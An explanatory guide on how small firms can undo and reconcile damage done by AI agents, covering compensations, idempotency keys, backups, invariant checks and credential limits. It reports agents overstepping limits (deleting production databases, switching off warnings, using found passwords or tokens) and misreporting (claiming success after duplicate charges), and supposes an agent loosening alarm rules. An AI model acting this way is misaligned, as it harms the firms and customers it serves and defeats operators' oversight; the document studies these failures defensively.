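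### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is reversible if the firm can undo it completely. It is compensable if the firm can't undo it but can offset it with another step, called a compensating action. It is irreversible if the firm can neither undo it nor properly offset it.

| What the agent did | Type of effect | What the firm can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved an appointment in the stylist's calendar | Reversible | Move it back | Nothing, if nobody saw the change |
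| Charged a customer $100 by mistake | Compensable | Refund $100 | Two entries on the card statement, and perhaps a fee |
| E-mailed a customer that her booking was cancelled | Irreversible | Send a correction | The first e-mail, and whatever she did after reading it |

Effects become harder to undo over time. At 14:01 the firm can restore the appointment's original time without anyone knowing, but by 15:00 the stylist may have seen the change and made other plans for the original hour.

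### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed an orderly way to run compensating actions. They were dealing with database jobs that took so long that they held up shorter ones. Their solution was to split a long job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, which finish one at a time so that other work can go on in between. Each step has its own compensation, C1, C2, …, Cn. If every step succeeds, the job is done. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

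T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Suppose a customer books a wedding package. The firm's program reserves a stylist (T1), charges the card (T2) and tries to book a photographer at another company (T3). The photographer is busy, so T3 fails. The program refunds the card (C2) and then frees the stylist (C1). It works backwards so that it never undoes a step while a later one still depends on it.

Other users can see a saga's steps before the whole saga finishes. The stylist looked busy for a few minutes, so another customer may have gone to a different salon, and the compensations that free the hour don't bring that customer back.

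### Two hundred cancelled cars

Now suppose one of the firm's clients rents out cars. At 14:00 an agent that should have removed test reservations instead cancels 200 real ones. For each, the program marks the reservation as cancelled, releases the car, refunds a $100 deposit and e-mails the customer. Every step succeeds, so nothing triggers the compensations. A customer complains at 18:00.

Four hours later, other people have rented 30 of the cars. If the firm undid the steps in reverse order, it would e-mail all 200 customers that their reservations stand and charge their deposits again before discovering that 30 of them have no car. Reverse order suits a job that stopped halfway a moment ago, but after four hours the firm has to start with whatever other people may have taken, which here is the cars.

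The firm should therefore hold the 170 cars that are still free and ask the customers who had booked them whether they still want them. If 20 have already rented elsewhere, 150 remain, and the firm can collect $15,000 of the $20,000 it refunded. A mistaken refund is harder to offset than a mistaken charge, because the firm needs the customer's agreement and a working card to take the money again. The firm also needs to call the 30 customers without a car and probably offer them a replacement or some money.

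Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list eight ways in which outside effects can go wrong. One, which they call a phantom compensation, occurs when the firm offsets the original effect but something an outsider did because of it remains in place. In their example, a supplier acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. They conclude that the only remedy is to prevent the problem by controlling when outsiders can see the effect.

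### Holding e-mails until the job is certain

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a developer labels each of an agent's tools by the kind of effect it has. When the agent calls a reversible tool, Atomix runs it immediately. When the agent tries to send an e-mail, Atomix stores the message and tells the agent that it is queued.

When the agent finishes its job, Atomix closes the list of what the job read or changed, waits until no earlier work on the same records can interfere, and then releases the e-mail. If the job fails, Atomix deletes the e-mail and runs the compensations for any actions already taken. For example, if an agent has reserved a hotel and a car for a holiday but the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car, perhaps for a fee, and the traveller never gets a false confirmation.

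Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with jobs that should have ended without sending an e-mail. They ran 100 trials of each method for each of five causes of failure. The table shows how many e-mails were sent anyway.

| Why the job failed | No protection | Saga | Replay from a checkpoint | Atomix | Atomix with the e-mail tool mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool failed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
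| The agent tried several plans and this one lost | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Data the job relied on had changed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A final check rejected the job | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A call timed out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total of 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 300 |

Sagas failed under four of the five causes because no compensating action can unsend an e-mail. Replaying from a checkpoint failed under two because it repeated the call. Atomix leaked no e-mails and, like the other methods, delivered all 500 that it should have sent. Two other designs that hold e-mails back also leaked none, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

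Each cell is either 0 or 100, so these totals show which situations a method can handle. They don't estimate how often a business would send a wrong e-mail, which depends on how often each kind of failure occurs.

The last column shows how much the results depend on the labels. In a separate test with wrong labels, 17 of 200 irreversible effects leaked. Labels are easy to get wrong. A developer at the booking firm might label "delete calendar entry" as reversible because the program can create the entry again, without knowing that the calendar company e-mails everyone invited about the deletion. Atomix also can't hold back an e-mail that the agent sends by another route, for example with a mail password it found in a file.

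Atomix alone would not have saved the 200 car reservations either, because that job completed normally and Atomix would have released the e-mails. In a test with 22 jobs that broke a business rule, Atomix let all 22 through, but it stopped them all once the researchers added a check before the release. The booking firm could add a rule that holds any job with more than 20 cancellations until a person approves it. This would help only if the rule held the refunds and the release of the cars as well as the e-mails.

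Some jobs can't delay every action that affects an outside system. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to find out how the other side reacts. If a job ends with two irreversible steps at different companies, one may succeed and the other fail, and no software on the firm's side can prevent this.

### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

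The methods so far require the program to know which steps succeeded. Suppose an agent asks the payment provider to charge a customer $100 and gets no answer. The request may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the provider may have charged the card and the reply got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, so retrying could charge the customer twice, and giving up could leave the payment uncollected.

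| What the agent does | Request never arrived | Charged, but reply lost | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Assumes it worked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks with the provider, and sends it again if there is no charge | 1 | 1, if the provider's list is up to date | 2 |
| Sends it again with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the agent sends with a payment request. If the provider receives the same key twice, it charges the card only once and returns the original result. Without a key, a firm that issues a refund as a precaution may be refunding a payment that never happened.

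Li (2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*) ran 25,930 simulated jobs with nine recent models and deliberately disrupted the delivery of requests and replies. The six strongest models usually checked whether an action had gone through before sending the request again. When only the reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the models saw no error, and the action happened twice in 74% of cases.

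Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. If the request never arrived, the agent can finish the job only by sending it again, say after ten minutes. But if the original request is just slow and will take effect after eleven minutes, the agent can't tell the difference at ten, so it sends the request again and the customer pays twice. Waiting works only if the firm knows the longest possible delay. When Li's simulated delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of cases, and the average job took 50 minutes. Using keys gave the right result in 92% of cases, in under a minute.

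When every simulated service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of the jobs with a failure, and the share with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Li caused a failure in each of the jobs counted here, so everyday duplicate rates would be much lower.

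Software libraries often repeat failed requests automatically, which Li found lowered the share of correct results from 72% to 50%. A small firm should therefore switch off automatic retries for any request without a key. Li also found that the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the jobs with a duplicate, so the firm would have to find the second charge itself or wait for the customer to complain.

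### Where keys fail

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the provider recognizes it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 12 kinds of job in which the reply got lost. Retrying without keys duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Adding keys eliminated duplicates in the three kinds of job that used a service that recognized them, but lowered the overall rate only to 45% because the other nine did not.

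Agents can also mishandle keys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model writes each request afresh, so a retry may differ from the original and a key computed from its text may not match. It also notes that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat a payment it has already made. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key next to an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models got all 40 right with either wording. It is safer for ordinary software to create one key for each intended payment, store it outside the agent's context and attach it to every attempt.

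Idempotency keys also expire. If the provider keeps them for 24 hours and a job that stops on Friday at 17:00 resumes on Monday at 09:00, the old key no longer prevents a second charge. By then the original request has almost certainly either taken effect or failed, so asking the provider what happened is much more reliable than it was on Friday.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a planning program that recommends whether an agent should check, wait, retry, compensate or hand the job to a person. Agents given this advice verifiably completed 30 of 58 tasks, compared with 9 for agents given only the evidence. A safety check blocked risky actions in both groups, so the advice mainly helped agents finish their work. But the planner was given the possible delays in advance, information that a small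 firm rarely has.

Asking a person is often the best choice. In Li's experiments, the strongest models caused fewer duplicates when a service offered no way to check (13%) than when it did (28% to 31%). When they couldn't check, the models usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in the simulation. A real employee would have to phone the provider and might not get through before the deadline.

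### Can software find the compensations?

Writing a compensation for every tool is tedious, and an agent may combine its tools in unplanned ways. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates much of this work. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, it tries again, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally works back through the log and compensates each step. The firm's developer or the tool's description can specify that "cancel flight" offsets "book flight", or the software can query a language model to find the match.

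In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. Perera and colleagues let a model work out the compensations and ran the test three times with each method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent using RAC left no bookings behind in two of the three runs, while an ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC also failed all three. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but they do show that a firm shouldn't rely on a model to work out compensations without testing this on its own tools.

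If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is wrong for a tool that sends e-mail, which has no compensation because nobody can take back a sent message. The firm should treat a missing compensation as a reason to hold the call for approval.

Tool descriptions rarely help with recovery. Many providers describe their tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Its standard labels can mark a tool as destructive or safe to repeat, but have no place for a key, a way to check the outcome, or a compensation. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools, 45% of them from one publisher. Of the rest, 47% had no labels.

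### One number for the whole task

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) proposes that providers take on more of the work. The agent's software would send an identifier for the task with every request. A provider would pass the identifier on to any other company it calls, and could later reverse everything done under it. Changes could also remain tentative until the firm confirms them. Idempotency keys would come from the same identifier, so a repeated task would produce the same keys.

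With such a system, the car rental company could have sent one request to cancel all 200 refunds if they were still tentative at 18:00. Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a provider should keep changes tentative. If the period is too short, the provider may cancel the work of a slow but legitimate task, but a longer period makes customers wait longer for their money. The identifier also wouldn't help with the 20 customers who had read the e-mail and rented a car elsewhere.

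The proposal depends on providers taking part, but the booking firm can start using task identifiers by itself. It can log every refund, e-mail and calendar change with the task's identifier and the provider's reference number. If someone discovers on Friday that Monday's task was wrong, the firm can look up which outside effects it has to deal with. The log should be stored outside the booking database, because restoring that database to Monday morning would delete those entries.

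## Reconciling records across systems after a restore

A restore rolls back only the firm's own data. When the booking firm restores its 02:00 copy, the payment provider, mailboxes and calendars still show everything that happened up to 14:00. Someone then has to reconcile the systems, which means comparing their records and resolving the differences. This can recover lost bookings from records in the other systems. It also guards against charging or refunding people twice, which may happen if the firm relies on a database that is twelve hours out of date.

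Reconciliation matters most when the newest surviving copy is old, as it seemed to be at PocketOS in April 2026. An archived database log would have reduced the gap between the last recoverable data and the loss to about a second.

### How PocketOS rebuilt its bookings

After the deletion on Friday 24 April, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got its customers working again but left large gaps in their data. On Saturday, some rental companies couldn't find any record of people who came to collect cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Jer Crane, the founder, spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from calendar entries, confirmation e-mails and Stripe payment histories. The three sources probably filled different gaps, since a payment shows who paid and how much, a calendar entry shows when the rental is, and a confirmation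 usually shows what the customer chose.

Companies that had signed up for PocketOS during the missing three months no longer had accounts in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

He posted that estimate before Railway recovered the data, so the work may well have taken less time. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. The recovered database could have shown how accurate the hand-built bookings were, but the news reports don't compare the two. The recovery presumably created a second reconciliation job, because any bookings customers had entered in the old version since Friday needed merging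 into the recovered one.

### Why separate systems disagree after a restore

In *Consistent Disaster Recovery for Microservices*, Pardon, Pautasso and Zimmermann examine programs made up of many small services, each with its own database. They argue that a company must either block users' changes while it backs up all the services or accept inconsistent copies taken at slightly different moments. Normally, small differences between services disappear once unfinished work completes. After a restore, the programs that were doing that work are no longer running, so the differences remain until someone repairs them.

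The paper distinguishes three kinds of damage, all of which can occur at the booking firm. A calendar entry may point to booking 84,317, which the restored database doesn't contain (a broken link). The provider may hold a payment that no booking refers to (orphan state). The database may also have no record of something that another system recorded, such as a refund (missing state). Broken links are the easiest to notice, because someone who follows one gets an error. An orphaned payment causes no error, so the firm may learn of it only when the customer turns up.

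One remedy in the paper is to restore every service to the time of the oldest backup. The booking firm can't do this, because the provider won't reverse a morning's payments to match the firm's database. Another is to keep related data in one database so that a single backup covers all of it. A small firm with one database already does this for its bookings and customers, so it only has to reconcile its accounts at other companies.

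### The procedure

1. Freeze the systems. Stop outgoing payments, e-mails and scheduled jobs, and write new bookings on a separate list. Save any messages that arrive from the payment provider, but don't process them yet.
2. Decide which system to believe for each field.
3. Export the records from every outside system, starting an hour before the backup and ending an hour after the deletion.
4. Match the records on an identifier that both systems store, such as the booking number.
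5. Sort the differences into records missing from the database, records missing from the outside system, and records that conflict.
6. Repair the database, starting with the appointments that are soonest.
7. Compare the totals, then resume payments and e-mails.

The extra hour in step 3 allows for differences between the systems' clocks and for customers who booked at 01:55 and paid at 02:05. The firm should also check which time zone each export uses. If one export is an hour off, about 25 bookings will fall outside the period.

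Step 2 works field by field because no outside system has a complete booking. For bookings made after 02:00, the firm might choose as follows:

| Field | Copy to believe | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Amount paid or refunded | Payment provider | Cash payments are missing |
| Hour of the appointment | Calendar | Staff may not have updated it |
| Service or vehicle | Confirmation e-mail | The customer may have changed it since |
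| Phone number | Restored database for existing customers, e-mail for new ones | Some e-mails don't include it |

The restored database can also reuse booking numbers. If the last booking before 02:00 was number 84,200, the database will number the next one 84,201, even though a customer received that number in a confirmation that morning. Two customers would then share a booking number, so the firm couldn't reliably use it to match their records. Before taking new bookings, the firm should move the counter well past any number it could have issued, for example to 90,000.

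### Working through the 300 bookings

Suppose the 300 lost bookings were numbered 84,201 to 84,500. Customers paid for 270 of them online, so the payment provider has records of them. Another 20 appear only in confirmation e-mails, because those customers planned to pay on arrival. The remaining 10 came in by phone and were recorded only in the database. Every payment is $100.

The provider's export lists 274 payments, because four customers paid that morning for bookings they had made earlier. It also lists the 40 refunds that the firm paid at 10:00, which the restored database still shows as owed.

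| Difference | Number | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Payment with no booking | 270 | Rebuild the booking |
| Confirmation e-mail with no booking | 20 | Rebuild the booking and mark it unpaid |
| Payment for a booking that the database lists as unpaid | 4 | Mark the booking as paid |
| Refund that the database lists as owed | 40 | Mark the refund as paid |
| Booking marked as paid online with no payment | 0 | Investigate |

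The last row should be empty. The database is older than the provider's records, so those records should already include every online payment in the database. An entry in that row would suggest that something was wrong before the deletion.

The firm knows about the 10 phone bookings only because their numbers are missing from the sequence. A database may also skip a number when a booking fails halfway, so a gap doesn't always mean a lost booking. Random identifiers would prevent new bookings from reusing old numbers, but they would reveal no gaps. The firm can ask its clients' staff which bookings they remember taking, and put a notice on its website. Some of the phone customers will still arrive unexpectedly, and may find that someone else has their appointment. Pardon and colleagues warn that restoring a reservation system with data loss probably leads to overbooking, so a car rental client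 might keep a car or two unbooked for the next week.

The firm adds up the morning's payments and refunds in the repaired database. The payments should come to 274 × $100 = $27,400 and the refunds to 40 × $100 = $4,000. Matching totals are necessary but don't prove that the repair is right. If someone has attached Ms Lind's payment to Mr Ortiz's booking, the payments still add up to $27,400. The firm should therefore also confirm that each payment belongs to exactly one booking and that the customer is the same on both.

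Even a perfect match would miss changes to older bookings, because the 300 covers only new ones. A customer who moved a booking made the week before to a new hour that morning made no payment, so only the calendar or an e-mail would show the move.

### What a payment record leaves out

Rebuilding the 270 paid bookings is easy only if the payment records contain enough detail. Suppose the payment provider's records show that Mr Ortiz paid a car rental company $180 on 5 December. A compact car costs $60 a day and a van costs $90, so he may have booked the compact for three days or the van for two. The rental dates are also unclear, because he may have paid in December for a vehicle he will collect in January.

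The rental company has to supply the missing details itself. Stripe's *Metadata use cases* explains that a payment intent, Stripe's record of an attempt to collect a payment, has no built-in field for a product or price. A business can instead attach its own labelled values, called metadata, with up to 50 per object and up to 500 characters in each, according to Stripe's *Metadata*. The rental company would need only four: the booking number, the vehicle, the collection time and the number of days. With those, Mr Ortiz's payment would be enough to rebuild his booking. Names and phone numbers don't belong there, because Stripe warns against storing personal data in metadata.

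Metadata on a charge can become outdated, because Stripe copies it from the payment intent once and doesn't carry over later changes. If Mr Ortiz switches from the van to the compact, the firm has to update the intent, and during a recovery it should read the intent instead of the charge. Refunds need their own details too. Stripe suggests recording why a refund was made and who was responsible, which for a refund made by an agent could include the agent's task identifier.

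An agent with the firm's secret Stripe key could also remove this information, because a single request can delete all the metadata on an object. The payment would remain, but it would again show only an amount and a date.

### A second store for every change

The firm can protect these details by keeping its own copy. When a payment succeeds, Stripe can send a message containing the metadata at that time to an address the firm chooses. If a program in the firm's backup account saves each message, later changes at Stripe don't affect the saved copy.

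Bookings can go to the same place. A change feed sends a message for every new, moved or cancelled booking to a second store, which keeps all the messages in order. With this feed, the firm could have recovered the 10 phone bookings as well. Staff could also have looked up the afternoon's appointments within minutes of the deletion, because reading the feed, unlike reading an archived database log, doesn't require rebuilding a database. The feed should read the database's log so that it includes changes an agent makes directly in the database.

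The second store should be append-only and closed to the agent, because otherwise an agent's mistaken cancellations could replace the correct bookings there too.

### Double-entry totals

Accountants check their records with double-entry bookkeeping, in which every amount that leaves one account has to arrive in another. Stripe uses this method to check its systems, which produce five billion events a day. Stripe's *Ledger* describes temporary accounts that should be empty once a payment has gone through all its steps. If one program records a charge for business A and another mistakenly releases the money for business B, the temporary account for A keeps its balance and a second account appears with its own balance. A simple search for temporary accounts that aren't empty finds both.

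The booking firm could create a temporary account for each online booking. When a customer books, the program adds $100, and when the provider reports the payment, it subtracts $100:

balance = amount booked − amount paid

A balance of +$100 after a day means a booking has no payment, and −$100 means a payment has no booking. Processing the morning's payments after the restore would leave 270 accounts at −$100, or −$27,000 in all. The firm has to check each account's balance as well as the sum, because a missing payment on one account and a missing booking on another add up to zero.

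This method detects wrong amounts and missing records. It wouldn't detect a wrong hour or vehicle at the same price.

### Comparing large sets of records by hash

The booking firm can compare a day's 600 bookings one by one. After five years it has about 1.1 million, and sending all of them from the second store every night would be wasteful. Comparing hashes requires sending far less data.

A Merkle tree arranges hashes in levels. Each system computes a hash for every booking, then combines the hashes in pairs:

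parent = hash(left child, right child)

The program repeats this with the parents until a single hash is left at the top. If the top hashes of two systems match, their bookings are almost certainly identical. If they differ, the program compares the two hashes below them and follows whichever one differs, level by level, down to the booking that caused the difference. With 1.1 million bookings there are 21 levels below the top, so finding one changed booking takes at most 1 + 2 × 21 = 43 comparisons. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 1.4 KB from the second store, compared with 35 MB for the hashes of all the bookings. The program needs more data if an agent has changed 3,000 scattered bookings, because it has to follow many branches.

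Both systems have to hash the same fields in the same format, since "14:00" and "2 pm" produce different hashes. They also have to group the bookings by something fixed, such as ranges of booking numbers. If they pair neighbours in a list, one missing booking near the start shifts all the later ones into different pairs, and most of the hash tree appears to differ.

A small firm can get most of the benefit from one hash per day of bookings. Five years of bookings takes about 1,825 hashes, and when one differs, the firm compares that day's 600 bookings directly. The method doesn't work with the payment provider because it never had most of the fields.

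### Checking every night for silent corruption

The comparison that repairs a database after a restore can also reveal damage before anyone complains. Pardon and colleagues recommend running a consistency checker regularly. The firm needs a list of invariants, which are statements that should always be true of its data:

| Invariant | What a breach might mean |
|---|---|
| Every online payment has exactly one booking | An agent deleted a booking, or a retry charged someone twice |
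| Every refund belongs to a cancelled booking | An agent refunded the wrong customer |
| Every booking has the same hour in the database and the calendar | An agent changed one of them |
| No stylist has two bookings at the same hour | A merge combined two changes that clash |

The agent that moved 3,000 future bookings by an hour on Monday at 14:00 changed no payments, so the first two checks would pass. If the agent changed only the database, the third would fail at 03:00 on Tuesday, 13 hours after the mistake. The firm would learn of the mistake more than three days before the customer's complaint on Friday, and could correct most of the appointments before anyone arrived at the wrong time.

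The third check doesn't help if the agent changed the calendar too, which could easily happen because booking programs often update the calendar automatically. Both systems then show the same wrong time, 15:00. More copies wouldn't help if the same program writes to all of them, so the firm has to compare the bookings with something the agent couldn't change. Last night's locked backup is the best choice. If customers normally move 60 bookings a day and 3,000 bookings have a different hour from the night before, somebody should find out why. Opening hours are another independent check. A salon that opens at 09:00 usually has some customers at that hour, so a week without any would be suspicious.

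### Thresholds and false alarms

Some differences between systems are harmless and caused only by timing. If a customer pays seconds before the check runs, the payment may be visible before the booking is. Stripe's search doesn't show new records until they are indexed, so a check that uses it can wrongly report recent payments as missing. Stripe itself takes up to four days to take in and verify 99.99% of its dollar volume.

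If 1% of the firm's 600 daily bookings caused a false alarm, staff would get six a day and would probably soon stop reading them. The firm can avoid most of these by ignoring records less than an hour old and reporting a difference only if it is still there the next night. The second rule delays reports of real damage by a day, so it shouldn't apply when the number of differences jumps sharply. If 3,000 calendar entries don't match, the system should alert someone immediately, even at night.

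An alarm for large jumps would miss an agent that damages ten bookings a night, so the firm should also keep a list of unresolved differences and how long each has been open. Stripe tracks how long unresolved balances have lasted, and lets its teams exclude problems with a known cause from the alerts. A small firm should put an end date on any such exception so it doesn't hide the next mistake.

The program that runs these checks needs its own read-only credential. No agent should be able to edit the rules. An agent told to get rid of the alarms might loosen a rule or delete the payment that doesn't match.

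### Letting an agent do the repair

An agent could save a lot of time during reconciliation. If an employee needs five minutes to rebuild each booking, the 290 recoverable ones take about 24 hours. An agent can read the confirmation e-mails, extract the hours and vehicles, and match payments to customers even when their names are spelled differently. If a person then checks each result for half a minute, that takes about two and a half hours.

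The agent shouldn't write its results directly to the live database, because it may fill a gap with a plausible guess. Given Mr Ortiz's $180 and no other details, it might enter the van for two days, and the total would still match. Staff who would have phoned him about a blank field would then have no reason to call.

A safer approach is to give the agent the exported files and a branch of the restored database, but no credentials for the live systems. The agent must name the payment, e-mail or calendar entry that each value came from, and leave a field empty if it has no source. A separate program can then check that the agent used each payment once, changed no existing bookings outside the list of conflicts, and added no more than 300 new ones. A person then reviews and approves the results. Stripe has a similar rule for its own staff. Before anyone corrects its financial records, a tool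 reports what the correction would change, and every correction goes through a two-phase review.

The firm should keep these sources after the repair. *Always-On Agents* describes an experiment by Kwon (2026) in which an outdated conclusion stored without its source was worse for an agent than no memory, because the agent was confident in it and couldn't correct it. A rebuilt booking without a source creates a similar problem. If a customer later disputes the vehicle, staff need to know whether it came from her confirmation or from a guess.

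Little is known about how often agents make such repairs correctly. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what it cost. The survey covers the memory and other records that agents keep between tasks, so such figures may exist for ordinary databases. Atlassian and Google, for example, have published how much data they recovered and how long it took, but their staff did the recovery, not agents.

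A firm can measure how accurately an agent rebuilds its bookings by running a drill before an accident, while it still has the correct records to compare against. It restores last night's copy to a test server, gives the agent the morning's exports, and compares the rebuilt bookings with the live ones. If the agent finds 290 of 300 bookings but assigns 12 of them the wrong vehicle, the firm can add the vehicle to its payment metadata and repeat the drill.

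## What a small software firm should build by default

A ten-person firm may have only two or three programmers, and work on recovery takes their time away from the product. People who write about agents and data loss disagree about how to spend that time. Some would store every change as an event, while others would keep an ordinary database and back it up properly. Some want hosting companies and toolmakers to remove the dangerous commands, and others want firms to keep agents away from live systems. A firm can combine these approaches, but it has to choose which to start with.

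### Store every change

Smits thinks event sourcing makes it safe to let agents write to live data, and he expects a second agent to correct many of the first one's mistakes. If an agent files an invoice under the wrong category, another can compare it with the vendor's earlier invoices and add a correction before a person sees the error.

Companies that sell event-sourcing software agree with him. Axoniq's *AI Agent Explainability* calls it "irresponsible" to store only the current state when agents approve loans or change patient records, because the firm can't find out later why an agent acted as it did. In *Event Sourcing as the Data Foundation for Reliable AI Agents*, a talk for the vendor Kurrent, Tony Young adds that every update and deletion destroys context that agents need.

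Axoniq's *Event Sourcing for the Other 95%* admits that event sourcing is still niche after fifteen years, but argues that AI can now do the hardest parts, such as handling old event formats and rebuilding projections. In *Event Sourcing in the Age of AI*, Axoniq's founder, Allard Buijze, and its chief executive explain how to adopt the method without a rewrite. However, the framework that would hide the difficult parts from programmers is still only planned.

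Some critics of event sourcing helped to spread it. Arkency's *Event-sourcing whole app* collects their opinions. Greg Young, who popularized the method, described building a whole system on it as a common and serious mistake. Udi Dahan, another well-known software designer, said that simple logging usually meets the need for an audit trail. Young was speaking in 2016, long before agents had access to live databases, but he objected to the method's cost, which remains. Microsoft says the complexity isn't justified for most systems and warns that moving to or from event sourcing is expensive.

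Even supporters of event sourcing advise limiting its use. Cratis, a vendor that makes it the default, doesn't recommend it for every table. Dudycz (2021), in *When not to use Event Sourcing?*, advises firms to choose it for one part of a program at a time, starting with something unimportant. He once stopped a project from adopting it because he was the only person across several teams who knew how it worked. A coding agent could now write much of the event-sourcing code, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was right.

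### Keep the ordinary database and back it up

In *Event Sourcing: The Archaeology Tax*, Voss favors PostgreSQL with an audit table. Whenever a row changes, a trigger records the old value, the new value, the time and the user. Programmers already understand this design, and the website can read the current bookings without waiting for a projection to update.

The firm can use the audit table to undo mistaken edits and point-in-time recovery to restore a dropped table, and a locked backup in another account survives if an agent deletes everything else. The strongest argument for this approach is that a firm can add all three to a program it already has.

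Voss estimates that the trigger takes five lines of SQL, but that doesn't include setting up permissions. The agent needs its own database account, or the audit table will show only that "the program" made the change. That account should not have owner rights, because they would let the agent drop the audit table. The table records that a booking moved from 14:00 to 15:00, but not why, unless the firm's program supplies a reason. Smits would say that a person needs that reason to decide whether the change was a mistake.

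### Make hosts and tools safer

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools for this kind of data loss. He leads the team behind Prisma's open-source software for defining and querying database tables. Older versions suggested a reset command, which emptied the database, whenever the database got into a state the software couldn't manage. Warnings did little to stop agents, because the error messages included the option that switched the warnings off. In one case, a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables.

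Prisma 8, which Madden announced in July 2026, has no reset command. When an update would destroy data, it stops and lists the tables or columns it would drop. A programmer or an agent can accept the list with a flag, but the flag covers only the items on the list. Prisma 8 also plans migrations without the scratch database that older versions wiped at the start of every run. In those versions, anyone who entered the live database's address in the scratch database's field would have lost all the live data.

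Each database also has a marker for its schema version, and a migration runs only if the marker matches the version it was written for. Madden writes that this check stops a migration aimed at the wrong database. It works only if the two databases have different versions, and a test database often has the same version as the live one just before a migration.

He concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database password from opening its own connection. Prisma is therefore planning a service that will take a backup and then run migrations for the firm, so that neither the programmers nor their agents need the password.

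Railway has made similar changes. Besides the 48-hour delay before deletions, Abdelwahab describes a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and limits them to a fixed set of tools and the projects the user selects. An agent could still use an older token it found on the laptop, so his claim that the connection means an agent can't "go rogue" is too strong. As of April, Railway's Guardrails feature let administrators block only two actions, neither of which was a deletion.

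When a supplier makes a command reversible, it protects all its customers, including those who never think about backups. But a firm can't rely on its suppliers alone, because it doesn't decide which commands they make reversible or when. Railway's deletion delay, for example, doesn't apply to a table that an agent drops inside the database.

### Keep live credentials away from agents

Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself and has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He notes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that someone could still turn the protection off from the command line, but not by accident.

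Halamish and Tokarev would let agents keep more access but require approval for irreversible actions. They also recommend that an agent never have more permissions than the person it works for. That rule would not have protected DataTalks.Club, because Grigorev had permission to delete everything.

Approvals take time, and people skip them. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that some programmers give agents more autonomy partly because it is faster. An Amazon engineer told her that people come to rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing the code. Halamish and Tokarev mention an agent that deleted large parts of a Windows drive during a session left unattended for about 40 minutes. An approval rule would have made the agent wait, but people leave agents unattended because they don't want to approve commands.

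Removing the credentials is the more reliable of the two because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. But a person or a separate program then has to make every change to the live system. This is a small nuisance for a firm that uses agents only to write code, but a firm whose agents answer customers and reschedule bookings can't work this way.

Halamish and Tokarev don't expect approvals to prevent every failure. They think crude deletions will become rarer and hidden corruption more common, and a person reviewing a request for approval is less likely to recognize a harmful edit than a deletion.

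### What deletions cost in an average year

A firm can compare these approaches by estimating its expected loss:

yearly loss = incident rate × (downtime cost + cost of lost records + chance that no copy survives × value of the business)

The figures below are assumptions. Suppose the booking firm is worth $2 million and has a 5% chance each year that an agent deletes its database, which is one deletion in 20 years. An eight-hour outage turns away 200 customers at $20 each, or $4,000. Restoring the nightly copy loses 300 bookings, or $6,000. The firm keeps its backups in the same account as its database, so there is a 20% chance that no copy survives:

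0.05 × ($4,000 + $6,000 + 0.20 × $2,000,000) = $20,500 a year

Almost all of this comes from the small chance of losing the whole business. Now suppose the firm adds a locked backup in a separate account, which reduces the chance of total loss to 1%:

0.05 × ($4,000 + $6,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000) = $1,500 a year

The backup saves $19,000 a year. It costs about $600 a year, with roughly $90 going to storage and the rest to five hours of work at $100 an hour. It pays for itself if deletions happen more often than about once in 630 years, which is an annual rate of 600 / (0.19 × 2,000,000), or about 0.0016.

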